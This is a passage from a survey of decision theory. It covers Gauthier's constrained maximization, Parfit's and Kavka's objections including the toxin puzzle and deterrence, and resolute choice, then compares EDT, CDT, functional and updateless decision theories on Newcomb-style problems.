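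Kment's theory mixes CDT and EDT. It agrees with EDT if you are certain that facts beyond your influence determine your choice, agrees with CDT if you are certain that they don't, and takes a weighted average of the two if you are unsure. On this theory, a convinced determinist should take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and should give up the extra $1,000 in a version of Elga's bet on the past where determinism is certain. Many causal decision theorists will think that this concedes too much to EDT.

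Kment's method can also favour denying something you believe. Suppose you have to assert or deny a deterministic law, and care only about speaking the truth. There is a 60 per cent chance that the law is true and you are determined to deny it, a 10 per cent chance that it is true and you are determined to assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that it is false and nothing determines what you will say. You are therefore 70 per cent confident of the law. To evaluate asserting it, you set aside the first possibility. The law is true in 10 of the remaining 40 per cent, so you would have a 1 in 4 chance of speaking the truth. To evaluate denying it, you set aside the second possibility. The law is false in 30 of the remaining 90 per cent, so you would have a 1 in 3 chance. On this method, then, you should deny the law. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, since asserting the law could never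 have been right in the most likely case.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson try to stay closer to CDT. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they hold the laws fixed when considering what would happen if you acted otherwise. But as Kment notes, they also describe a case in which CDT goes wrong if it simply combines its usual rule with counterfactuals that hold the laws fixed. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2021), they base the decision only on counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation. In Ahmed's bet, this means ignoring the prospect of winning $10 by raising your arm, which you already know can't happen. Their approach keeps the idea that choice depends on what *would* happen, but it needs a principled account of which counterfactuals to ignore, so that causal decision theorists can't just ignore whichever ones give embarrassing advice.

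### Being able to act otherwise and being disposed to

In the original story, Omar never asks Ruth to forgive the debt. Her willingness concerns a situation in which he asks her by letter. She never received such a letter, so the past in that situation is obviously different. We don't have to imagine her acting differently after exactly the same history.

If determinism is true, Omar's asking would still have required either a miracle or a slightly different past. But on Lewis's view the miracle can occur in Omar's brain, and on Dorr's view the past can differ microscopically without changing Ruth's character. Either way, she would have read the letter and forgiven him, so the dispute about miracles doesn't affect whether she was willing.

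Whether Ruth could have refused once Omar had asked is a separate question about her abilities. Incompatibilists have an argument that she couldn't, which resembles Dorr's puzzle. They say that if Ruth had done any of the things she was able to do, the past and the laws would have been the same. If determinism is true, it follows that she was able to do only what she did. Dorr replies that we already have to reject one of the corresponding premises about what would have happened if she had refused. If the past would have been slightly different in that case, why assume that she can do only what would leave it exactly the same? This doesn't prove that she could have refused, but it does mean that incompatibilists need some further reason for thinking that she couldn't.

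People can be disposed to act in a certain way without being able to do otherwise. If Ruth were so soft-hearted that she could never bring herself to turn a debtor away, she would be unable to refuse Omar but still willing to forgive him. People can also have an ability they are not disposed to use. In the ordinary sense of "could", Ann could have produced cleanly if Ben had, but she wouldn't have.

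To be willing to act in a situation that never arises, a person need only be disposed to act that way if it did. Ruth's willingness to forgive Omar if he asks does require that she be able to forgive him, which follows from her being disposed to do so, but it doesn't require that she also be able to refuse.

The ability to do otherwise matters more when we blame people for being unwilling. Pinkert's On-the-hook principle applies to Ann and Ben only if the better outcome was open to them, which requires that they could have produced cleanly. An incompatibilist who believed in determinism could therefore agree with Pinkert about everything Ann would have done but deny that she was to blame.

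## If a disposition is worth having, is it rational to act on it?

Suppose your crops will be ready to harvest next week and your neighbour's a week later. Each of you would make $5,000 by harvesting alone. Getting help adds $3,000 and giving it costs $1,000, so if you help each other, you each make $7,000. But once your neighbour has helped you, helping her would cost you $1,000 and gain you nothing, because you don't care how she gets on and you are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, where you will never meet anyone from the district again.

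*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts this case, apart from the sums, from David Hume. Your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar, so she will help you only if you really are willing to help her afterwards. That willingness raises your earnings from $5,000 to $7,000, but acting on it when the time comes costs you $1,000 and gains you nothing.

### Gauthier's argument for keeping your word

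Gauthier gave his best-known treatment of such cases in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasts two sorts of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will bring him the best results from then on. A constrained maximizer does her part in fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with people she expects to do theirs, even if she could gain by cheating, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier's argument that it is rational to keep agreements runs roughly as follows:

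1. It is rational for people to aim at making their own lives go as well as possible.
2. Some beneficial arrangements are open only to people who would keep to them even when cheating would pay.
3. People can often tell who would keep to an arrangement, so they let constrained maximizers into arrangements from which they exclude straightforward ones.
4. Constrained maximizers gain more from these arrangements than they lose by not cheating.
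5. So constrained maximization is the rational disposition to have.
6. If a disposition to choose is rational, so are the choices that express it.
7. So it is rational to keep to an arrangement even when you would do better by cheating.

The third step depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions, but most of Gauthier's critics grant it for the sake of argument. They object to the sixth step, that acts inherit their rationality from the disposition behind them, which Darwall (1986) calls the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*. The fifth step calls a disposition "rational" only in the sense that a person benefits from having it, and it is unclear why that should make the resulting acts rational. The principle still sounds obvious, since we expect a fully rational person to choose rationally.

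Darwall traces the dispute to two ways of building a theory. The first starts from an ideal of the rational person and counts acts as rational if such a person would choose them, much as Kant starts from the good will. The second starts from an aim, such as having one's life go as well as possible, and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately. The two judgements can then differ, just as a consequentialist can hold that people with the best motives sometimes act wrongly. Gauthier needs the first approach for his sixth step, but he relies on the second to show that constrained maximization is the disposition to have, and Darwall thinks this undermines Gauthier's position.

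### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit defends an objection he had published in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. Suppose a robber threatens to start killing your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats will no longer work on you, so he leaves as soon as he can. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts you act irrationally, beating your children because you love them and burning your manuscripts because you want to preserve them.

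Gauthier replied that these acts are rational because they help convince the robber that you are immune to threats. Parfit therefore adds to the example that the robber watched you take the drug and knows what it does, so your acts only do harm. They come from a disposition that is good for you to have, so the Inheritance Principle still implies that they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

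One might answer that a drugged rampage is not a way of *choosing*, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Another of Parfit's cases avoids this reply. You are on a desert island with someone who has a bomb and tries to enslave you by repeatedly threatening to explode it. Each of you can see what the other is disposed to do, so your only protection is to become someone who ignores threats. This works until the other person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut.

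Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on any disposition you had good reason to acquire. You had good reason to start ignoring threats, so he accepted that you should keep the coconut and die. He later added that you must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made your life go better. This lets you hand over the coconut, because you can now see that the disposition is about to kill you. But Parfit supposes that ignoring threats saved your life some years ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has made your life go better on the whole, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that you should die rather than hand over the coconut, even though you are about to be rescued.

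The natural repair is to require that *having* the disposition be good for you at the moment you act. This avoids the bad result in the island case, but it undermines the argument about the harvest. Your willingness to help was good for you while your neighbour was deciding whether to help you, but once she has helped, you would be better off without it. On the repaired view, you can therefore rationally leave for Florida without helping her.

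Parfit also draws a comparison with useful beliefs. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, this belief would be useful but still false. Likewise, even if we would all do better by believing that it is rational to keep promises when doing so is worse for us, that would not make the belief true.

Gauthier accepts that useful beliefs can be false but denies that rational action works the same way. We judge a belief by whether it is true, which does not depend on how we came to hold it. He sees no reason to think single acts have a similar standard. On his later view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. If Parfit were right, rational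 deliberation would sometimes defeat its own purpose. Gauthier concedes that this is not a contradiction, but he thinks we should prefer an account that avoids it.

Parfit is right if the question is which of the acts now open to you would best serve your aim. It is no more surprising that irrational acts can benefit you than that false beliefs can. Gauthier has a better case if the question is how to make choices over a whole life, though the coconut example shows that he needs something subtler than "follow the best disposition".

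Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with a quicker objection. Gauthier originally started from the ordinary theory that an act is rational if it is best for the agent, and argued that, on this theory, we should believe a rival one. But if the ordinary theory is true, the rival is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, replies that the two theories agree about what to do when nobody else's choice depends on yours. Deciding what sort of person to be could be such a choice, so the ordinary theory could be right about that decision even if the rival is correct overall. This removes the contradiction, but Dean acknowledges that Gauthier still has to explain why it counts against a theory that following it defeats its aim.

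### Why not drop the disposition once it has worked?

Suppose your neighbour has helped you and gone home, and it is now your turn to help her. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) presents Gauthier with a dilemma. If you can drop your willingness to help her, then by the same reasoning that led you to acquire it, you should now drop it. The best disposition to have is now the straightforward maximizer's, so by the Inheritance Principle it is rational to act on that disposition and leave without helping her. If you can't drop your willingness, you will help her, but only as someone under hypnosis might. It may have been rational to make yourself unable to change your mind, but you would be helping her against your own preferences, and MacIntosh does not count that as a rational or voluntary act.

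His solution is to change what you want. In the prisoner's dilemma that the two copies faced, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3. Suppose you come to value cooperating with like-minded people for its own sake, which adds 1.5 to your payoff. Cooperating with such a person is now worth 3.5 to you, while exploiting them is still worth 3. You cooperate because you prefer to, and you have no reason to drop the preference afterwards. The change was also worth making by your old standards, since it gets you 2 instead of 1. Others can't take advantage of you, because your new preference covers only people who share it.

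This proposal avoids the dilemma by giving up the idea of constraint. A person who wants to cooperate is doing what she wants when she cooperates, so the proposal doesn't show that acting against your preferences can be rational. It also assumes that you can acquire a preference because it would be useful to have.

Other philosophers reply that MacIntosh has left out intentions, which are neither mechanisms nor preferences. Deciding to help your neighbour doesn't force you to do it, since you can still change your mind. But it makes sense to reconsider only if something happens that you hadn't allowed for, and you had allowed for your neighbour's helping you. *Toxic dispositions in strategic rational choice* (Crossley, 1996) defends Gauthier along these lines, arguing that an act is rational if it furthers the best plan, even when it isn't the best act taken by itself. Dean similarly thinks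 it "perverse" to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one just because the situation arises.

This seems a good answer to the charge that you would be acting involuntarily, but a less convincing reason not to reconsider. Once your neighbour has helped you, your willingness to help her can do no more good. MacIntosh's opponents need to explain why you should ignore that change merely because you expected it.

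### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you may keep it whether or not you drink.

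Getting rich this way is harder than it looks. You can't plan to form the intention tonight and change your mind tomorrow, because anyone who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids you to give yourself a new reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, and it also forbids hypnosis. You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain from drinking.

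Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention, or would at least find it extremely difficult. Intentions depend on our reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on our evidence. They are not orders we give ourselves, so we can't intend to do something just because the intention would be useful.

Being *disposed* to drink the toxin would not be enough. Suppose you know you are so absent-minded that you will probably mistake the vial for a glass of water tomorrow and drink it. You still don't intend to drink the toxin, so you don't get the million.

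Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink. He imagines that you could convince the billionaire by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. You would surely put up with this for a million dollars, and simply deciding to drink would get you the same money without the miserable night. He argues that once you have made a commitment, you should consider only acts compatible with it, provided you expected to be better off making the commitment and carrying it out than not making it at all. You would rather have a million dollars and a day's illness than neither, so on his view you should drink.

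The comparison with the couch is not entirely fair. Schwarz points out in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that people who have bound themselves to an act blindly carry out an earlier plan, rather than deciding to perform the act when the time comes. On the couch, you would swallow the toxin without needing a reason. But with the vial in your hand and the money in the bank, you have to decide, and knowing that you would have been willing to spend the night on the couch doesn't help.

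Gauthier and Kavka agree that rational people can't intend to do what they expect to have sufficient reason not to do. They disagree about whether you would have sufficient reason not to drink the toxin. A person who believes Gauthier's theory can form the intention to drink it and collect the million dollars. If Kavka is right, she gets the money because of a false belief about rationality.

### Intending to retaliate

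A country that threatens nuclear retaliation hopes it will never have to decide whether to retaliate. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

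Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 50 per cent if the country does not intend to retaliate and 2 per cent if it does. Without the intention, the expected harm is 0.5 × 100 = 50. With it, assuming the country would certainly retaliate, the expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4. Yet once an attack has happened, retaliating raises the harm from 100 to 200.

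Some threats are not like this because, as David Lewis notes in *Devil's Bargains*, the intention to carry them out may be too risky or unlikely to succeed. With these figures for harm, forming the intention is worthwhile only if it more than halves the chance of an attack.

Kavka calls intentions of this kind self-stultifying, because if they work, the occasion for acting on them never comes. He concludes that it can be right to form the intention to do something wrong, but that a rational and morally good person can't form it, because she sees that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. So it may be right for her to try to corrupt herself, perhaps through a re-education programme that she hopes will make her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka suspects that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to do this and failed, because she would have shown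 that she was willing to sacrifice her virtue and that it was too deeply rooted to remove.

If Kavka is right, a good person who foresees no adequate reason to retaliate can't intend to, but she might still be *disposed* to. Suppose a leader knows that she would lash out in fury if an attack came. She doesn't intend to do this, and she may dread it, but an enemy who knows her well has reason to be afraid. A country can also hand control of its weapons to vengeful officers or to an automatic device. Kavka regards a corrupted future self as another such agent. The enemy is deterred by the belief that retaliation would follow, whatever would cause it.

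Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational for a country to intend to retaliate, it is rational for it to retaliate when deterrence fails. Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliation would be. Gauthier answered that we can't consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. But as Parfit points out, successful deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate, and any retaliation that results is an unwelcome side effect.

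Mark Vorobej objected that retaliation would be irrational even by Gauthier's standards. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, explains that a disposition to retaliate is best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate is best afterwards. Gauthier thought that reassessing the disposition after an attack was double counting, because he had already allowed for the possibility that deterrence might fail when he recommended it. MacIntosh disagrees because the original calculation also included the chance of preventing the attack, which no longer exists.

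MacIntosh nevertheless thinks that the country should retaliate, because it should by then have come to *prefer* retaliating. He regards this change of preferences as rational, while Kavka regards it as self-corruption. Both could be right, because it might be advantageous to acquire a preference that no decent person would have.

Gauthier later gave up the view that it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed. Retaliating would leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat, so it fails the test that drinking the toxin passes. This revised view is much easier to accept. But a rational country could then foresee that it would not retaliate, so it could not sincerely threaten to, and its expected harm in the example above would be 50 instead of 4. Gauthier wanted a theory on which rational people don't suffer such losses. He acknowledges that no theory can fully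 achieve this, because we deliberate at different times and what seems best differs between them.

### Keeping to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan that is best at the outset and sticks to it, even at a stage where she would have chosen differently without a plan. He contrasts this with sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and rules out any plan she would not carry out. A sophisticated farmer foresees that she would leave for Florida without helping, so she harvests alone and makes $5,000, while a resolute farmer sticks to the plan and makes $7,000. The sophisticated farmer might do nearly as well by leaving a lawyer a deposit that she would forfeit if she broke her word, but she would have to pay the lawyer's fee.

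MacIntosh asks why anyone should keep to such a resolution if she would still prefer to break it. McClennen rejects the question's assumption that a later choice should depend only on what still lies ahead. In his view, the plan a person has been following can matter too. A resolute farmer therefore helps her neighbour, and the same reasoning seems to support drinking the toxin. It is harder to apply to a failed threat. The best plan at the outset may well include retaliating, but a country under attack can see that its plan has failed, whereas the resolute farmer can see that hers has left her $2,000 better off than the sophisticated farmer.

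In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that it is usually, but not always, reasonable to stick to plans. He says that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later acts, so they would do badly if they kept reopening settled questions. Rational people have sensible habits about when to reconsider, and someone with such habits may be right to stick to a plan even when thinking again would have changed her mind.

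In a later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives weight to how you can expect to feel afterwards. Suppose you resolve to drink only one glass of wine at dinner, but want another when the bottle comes round. If you know that tomorrow you would regret having it and be glad to have refused, you have good reason to keep your resolution. But after drinking the toxin, you would wish you hadn't, since the money was already yours. So you should not drink it, and if you can see this tonight, you can't rationally intend to. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about this.

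Bratman's test also seems to permit leaving for Florida, given that you care about neither your neighbour nor your word, and it counts against retaliating after an attack. His account makes intentions stable enough to survive a passing temptation, but it does not help people who can foresee that they will have no reason to act and will never regret not acting.

### Judging an act from an earlier moment

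In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher develops what he considers a more defensible version of Gauthier's idea. He holds that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that was best to have as of the "critical point", which is the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions before the choice.

Under Fisher's theory, you should help your neighbour in return if the critical point comes before she decides whether to help you. You should drink in the toxin puzzle if the critical point comes before midnight, and the country should retaliate if it comes before the attack. But a country that had a year to reflect after an attack would presumably have a natural opportunity to change its dispositions. The critical point would then fall after the attack, and by the theory's standard the country should not retaliate. The theory therefore makes the case for killing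 millions of people stronger when there is less time to think about it, which is odd.

Fisher does not think that intuitions about cases strongly favor either his theory or CDT. He defends his theory by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which we ordinarily use the idea of rationality. If one of those purposes is to encourage good ways of choosing, it makes sense to call an act rational because it comes from a good way of choosing. Parfit could reply that we also use the idea to decide what to do, and that encouragement to drink a vial of toxin is no use to the person holding it.

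Any theory of this sort also has to say which disposition is best, and that depends on the situations people are likely to meet. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You face the same two boxes as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put $1 million in the closed box if she judged that you would take both boxes in the original problem, and nothing if she judged that you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes here. If the demon judged correctly, people who would have taken both in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would have taken one leave with $1,000. Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition would do better unless we know more about the world.

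Farmers are in a better position to judge. A neighbour who helped only people who would not help her back would lose $1,000 every time, so there are probably few neighbours like her.

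## What do decision theories advise when your choice has been predicted?

The neighbour who decides whether to help with your harvest is a predictor, because she acts today on what she expects you to do next week. If she is usually right, your choice and her decision are correlated, even though she decides first. Decision theories disagree about how you should take that correlation into account.

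### Four ways to score an option

All the theories below score an option by its expected value, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Let *a* be an act, *x* everything the agent has observed, *o* an outcome, *U*(*o*) the value of that outcome to the agent, and *P* the agent's probabilities before it observed *x*. The sign Σ means that we add up over all the outcomes, and a vertical bar means "given". The scores are:

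- EDT: Σ *P*(*o* | *a*, *x*) × *U*(*o*)
- CDT: Σ *P*(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) × *U*(*o*)
- FDT: Σ *P*(*o* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)) × *U*(*o*)
- an updateless theory, in its causal form: Σ *P*(*o* | do(*π*)) × *U*(*o*)

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent supposes it has learned that it will do *a* and updates its beliefs about everything *a* is evidence about. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses do(*a*), Judea Pearl's notation for setting the act directly in a causal model, so that only the act and its effects change.

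*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) introduces functional decision theory (FDT), and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defends it in a philosophy journal. In FDT's formula, *F* is the agent's decision procedure, treated as a mathematical function, and *F*(*x*) is its output when the agent has observed *x*. (In full, *F* also takes as inputs the agent's probabilities and its map of what depends on what.) The agent supposes that the output is *a* and, within that supposition, changes everything that depends on the output, including its own act and the behaviour of anyone who is running the same procedure or has an accurate model of it.

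In the last formula, *π* is a policy. The agent finds the policy that scores best by the probabilities it had before observing anything, then performs the act that policy assigns to *x*. An evidential version of the theory leaves out the "do". The FDT formula is close to this one, because *x* appears in it only inside *F*(*x*). The agent learns from an observation which output it is choosing, but it still counts outcomes that the observation has ruled out.

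### Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent accurate predictor

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. EDT gives these scores:

- taking only the closed box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours taking one box. CDT favours taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. But a good predictor can follow this reasoning, so someone who accepts it will nearly always find the closed box empty.

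FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so if the agent's procedure had produced a different choice, the prediction would very probably have been different too. With these prizes, taking one box is the better choice under both theories as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. Someone could also reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it a rational way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes people take, not to how they decide, and anyone can take one box. This is a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged against one school of thought, but it doesn't settle whether the million was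 ever available to someone facing an empty box.

FDT and EDT give different advice when your choice is evidence about something that doesn't depend on a prediction of that choice. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. You then receive a letter from her asking for $1,000, which she sends only if exactly one of two things is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

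Given the letter, paying proves that your house is sound, so EDT favours paying. CDT and FDT both favour refusing, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on your act or on the decision procedure that produces it. Suppose that one house in a hundred has termites. People who would pay receive the letter whenever their houses are sound, so on average they lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. People who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all from termites.

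### When you can already see the million

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the second box full. The agent sees the $1,000,000 in the second box.

Under CDT and EDT, the agent should take both boxes, because it can see what they contain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT compares what the agent would get on average with each output its decision procedure could give on seeing a full box. If the output is to take one box, the million is there 99 times in 100 and the agent gets it. The other time, the box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000 instead, so the average is $990,010. If the output is to take both, the average is only $11,000. An agent that follows FDT therefore leaves the $1,000, even though it can see that the million is already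 there.

This sounds perverse, but many people have the opposite reaction to Parfit's hitchhiker, a case with the same structure. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make you pay, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether you mean it. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you reach the city, you are safe and gain nothing by paying.

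If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about who would pay, a person who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A person who wouldn't can expect to lose $990,000. The theories compare as follows:

| | In the desert, wants to be someone who would pay | In the city, pays | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | yes | no | dies |
| **EDT** | yes | no | dies |
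| **FDT** | yes | yes | lives, $1,000 poorer |
| **Updateless theories** | yes | yes | lives, $1,000 poorer |

Followers of CDT and EDT would gladly sign a binding contract in the desert to pay for their rescue. Without one, they can't sincerely promise to pay, because they can foresee that they will keep the money. Like the people in Kavka's toxin puzzle, they wish they were willing to follow through, but they aren't.

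Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons for following through. The first is that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had, which also saves the cost of a contract. The second is that a follower of EDT who expects to face transparent boxes would pay to avoid information. Blindfolded, they would face the ordinary problem, take one box and expect $990,000. On these figures the blindfold is worth up to $979,000, and it is strange to pay so much to avoid seeing something true. The third reason is that agents who follow FDT nearly always see a full box, while other agents nearly always see an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two reasons are persuasive because of the third.

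Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that the third reason depends on how we count. Among people looking at a million dollars, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT does better only if we also count its effect on which people get to see the million. Schwarz agrees that this effect is worth counting for someone designing an agent, but he doesn't think it bears on what to do with two full boxes in front of you.

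### Why updateless CDT takes one box but defects against a copy

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It follows logical connections as well as causal ones, and it doesn't update on what the agent has seen. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate these differences by classifying theories according to whether they track evidence, physical causes or logical consequences, and whether they update on observations. This gives six theories, which they compare on three problems, the last of which is the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies.

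| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **CDT** | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **FDT with updating** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defect |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |

The answers in the middle column depend only on whether a theory updates on what the agent sees. Once an agent takes account of the full box in front of it, the connection between its choice and the prediction no longer affects what it chooses, whatever kind of connection that is. Even an agent that chooses a whole policy would take both boxes if it picked the best policy *given* that the box is full.

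Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but defecting against a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, because it evaluates a policy by what the policy physically causes. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy affects both its own act and the prediction. Changing the policy directly therefore changes what is in the box, so the best policy is to take one box. Against a copy, the same source code produces both agents' policies. Changing one policy directly leaves the other unchanged, so defecting is better whatever the copy does. FDT instead evaluates a choice by what would happen if the code itself gave a different result, which would change both agents together.

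The mixed answers look unstable. Yudkowsky and Soares follow Lewis in treating the copies' dilemma as a form of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's source code on her own computer. The policy she examines is then another product of the same code, like the copy's, so by the same reasoning updateless CDT should favour taking both boxes. It favours taking one box only if the prediction comes from the agent's own policy, for example because the predictor inspected the agent itself. It is odd for the favoured choice to depend on which machine she examined if both are bound to give the same answer.

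The theories also differ in what an agent must find out before using them. For EDT, it is enough to observe how similar agents fare. For CDT, an experimenter can assign acts at random, and for updateless CDT, the experimenter can assign policies at random before the prediction. FDT requires knowing what would follow from a change in a mathematical function, and nobody has described an experiment that would reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a serious gap in FDT. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably good enough for most purposes, since it and FDT seem to disagree only in cases that many philosophers think are badly defined.

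When the boxes are transparent, the predictor has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If she forecast only whether the agent will take one box, an agent with the policy "take one box only if the million is missing" could make her wrong every time. Meacham avoids this by ruling such policies out. MacDermott and colleagues instead say that a prediction depends on the agent's policy, which exists whatever the agent sees.

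### Cohesive and policy-based theories

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses agents who do badly only because they can't bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that such failures don't count against a decision rule, but Meacham suggests that they do. On his "cohesive" theory, the agent picks a strategy *π* that covers every decision it might face, and scores it by Σ *I*(*o* : *π*) × *U*(*o*), where *U*(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o* and *I* is the agent's initial probabilities, the ones it ought to have with no evidence at all. If the agent is unsure what those are, it averages over the possibilities. The theory is updateless because it scores strategies with these initial probabilities. Meacham deliberately leaves open whether the colon is read evidentially or causally, so the theory can be a version of either EDT or CDT.

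Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a causal version that stays closer to the choice at hand. It scores an act *a* as Σ *C*(*o* | do(*π*ₐ)) × *U*(*o*), where *C* is the agent's current probabilities and *π*ₐ means being the kind of agent that does *a* in this problem. In MacDermott's terms, this is roughly updateless CDT. Although it starts from current probabilities, Barnett has it disregard some observations, because otherwise the connection with the predictor would be lost.

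A case that Barnett developed from a suggestion by Hilary Greaves shows the advantage of looking only at the present choice. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you registered your interest last year, you get $100 off, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. If you join now as though you had followed that plan, but you never registered, you lose $50. If *p* is the probability that you registered, the expected gain from joining is 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50 dollars, so you should join only if *p* is above one half. Barnett's theory gets this right because it treats last year's registration as beyond your control. The case also shows that Yudkowsky and Soares can't intend their first argument to apply to every case, because acting as though you had bound yourself makes sense only where other people have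 responded to what you would do.

Barnett hopes the theory will cover copies as well as predictors, because a twin has whatever decision procedure you have. But MacDermott's graph gives that result only if setting your policy also sets your twin's, and physically it doesn't. Timing is also a problem, because the prediction came before the choice, so a policy can cause it only if the policy already existed. Barnett accepts this and says that in choosing one box, you choose to *have been* the kind of agent that takes one. Most causal decision theorists will find this at least as hard to believe as the idea that you choose what is in the box.

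### Copies with different roles

Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT for advising its own followers to abandon it. For example, a follower of CDT who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow would become a different sort of agent today if they could. The version of FDT they published has the same problem in games where copies of an agent have different roles.

Suppose an agent is copied, and one copy then learns that it is the "guard" and the other that it is the "inmate". They play the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if one exploits the other. The only difference is that the guard gets an extra 1 whatever happens. Because the copies now have different information, the procedure's outputs for a guard and for an inmate are separate facts, and one could consistently be "cooperate" while the other is "defect".

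Under the published formula, the guard supposes a change in *F*(guard) but holds *F*(inmate) fixed. If the inmate cooperates with probability *c*, the guard expects 2*c* + 1 from cooperating and 2*c* + 2 from defecting, so it defects. The inmate defects by the same reasoning. The guard gets 2 and the inmate gets 1, but if both had cooperated they would have gotten 3 and 2. Before the roles were assigned, the agent had an even chance of each and would have wanted to commit to cooperating in both, since this raises its expected payoff from 1.5 to 2.5.

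Choosing a policy for both roles at once, as an updateless theory does, fixes the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to formulate FDT over policies and that this matters in some games with several agents, so the objection applies to their printed formula more than to their considered view. The objection does show that a theory can avoid updating without choosing a policy, as the printed formula does. An agent must both avoid updating and choose a policy if it is to act as it would have bound itself to act.

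### Taking the box with the bomb

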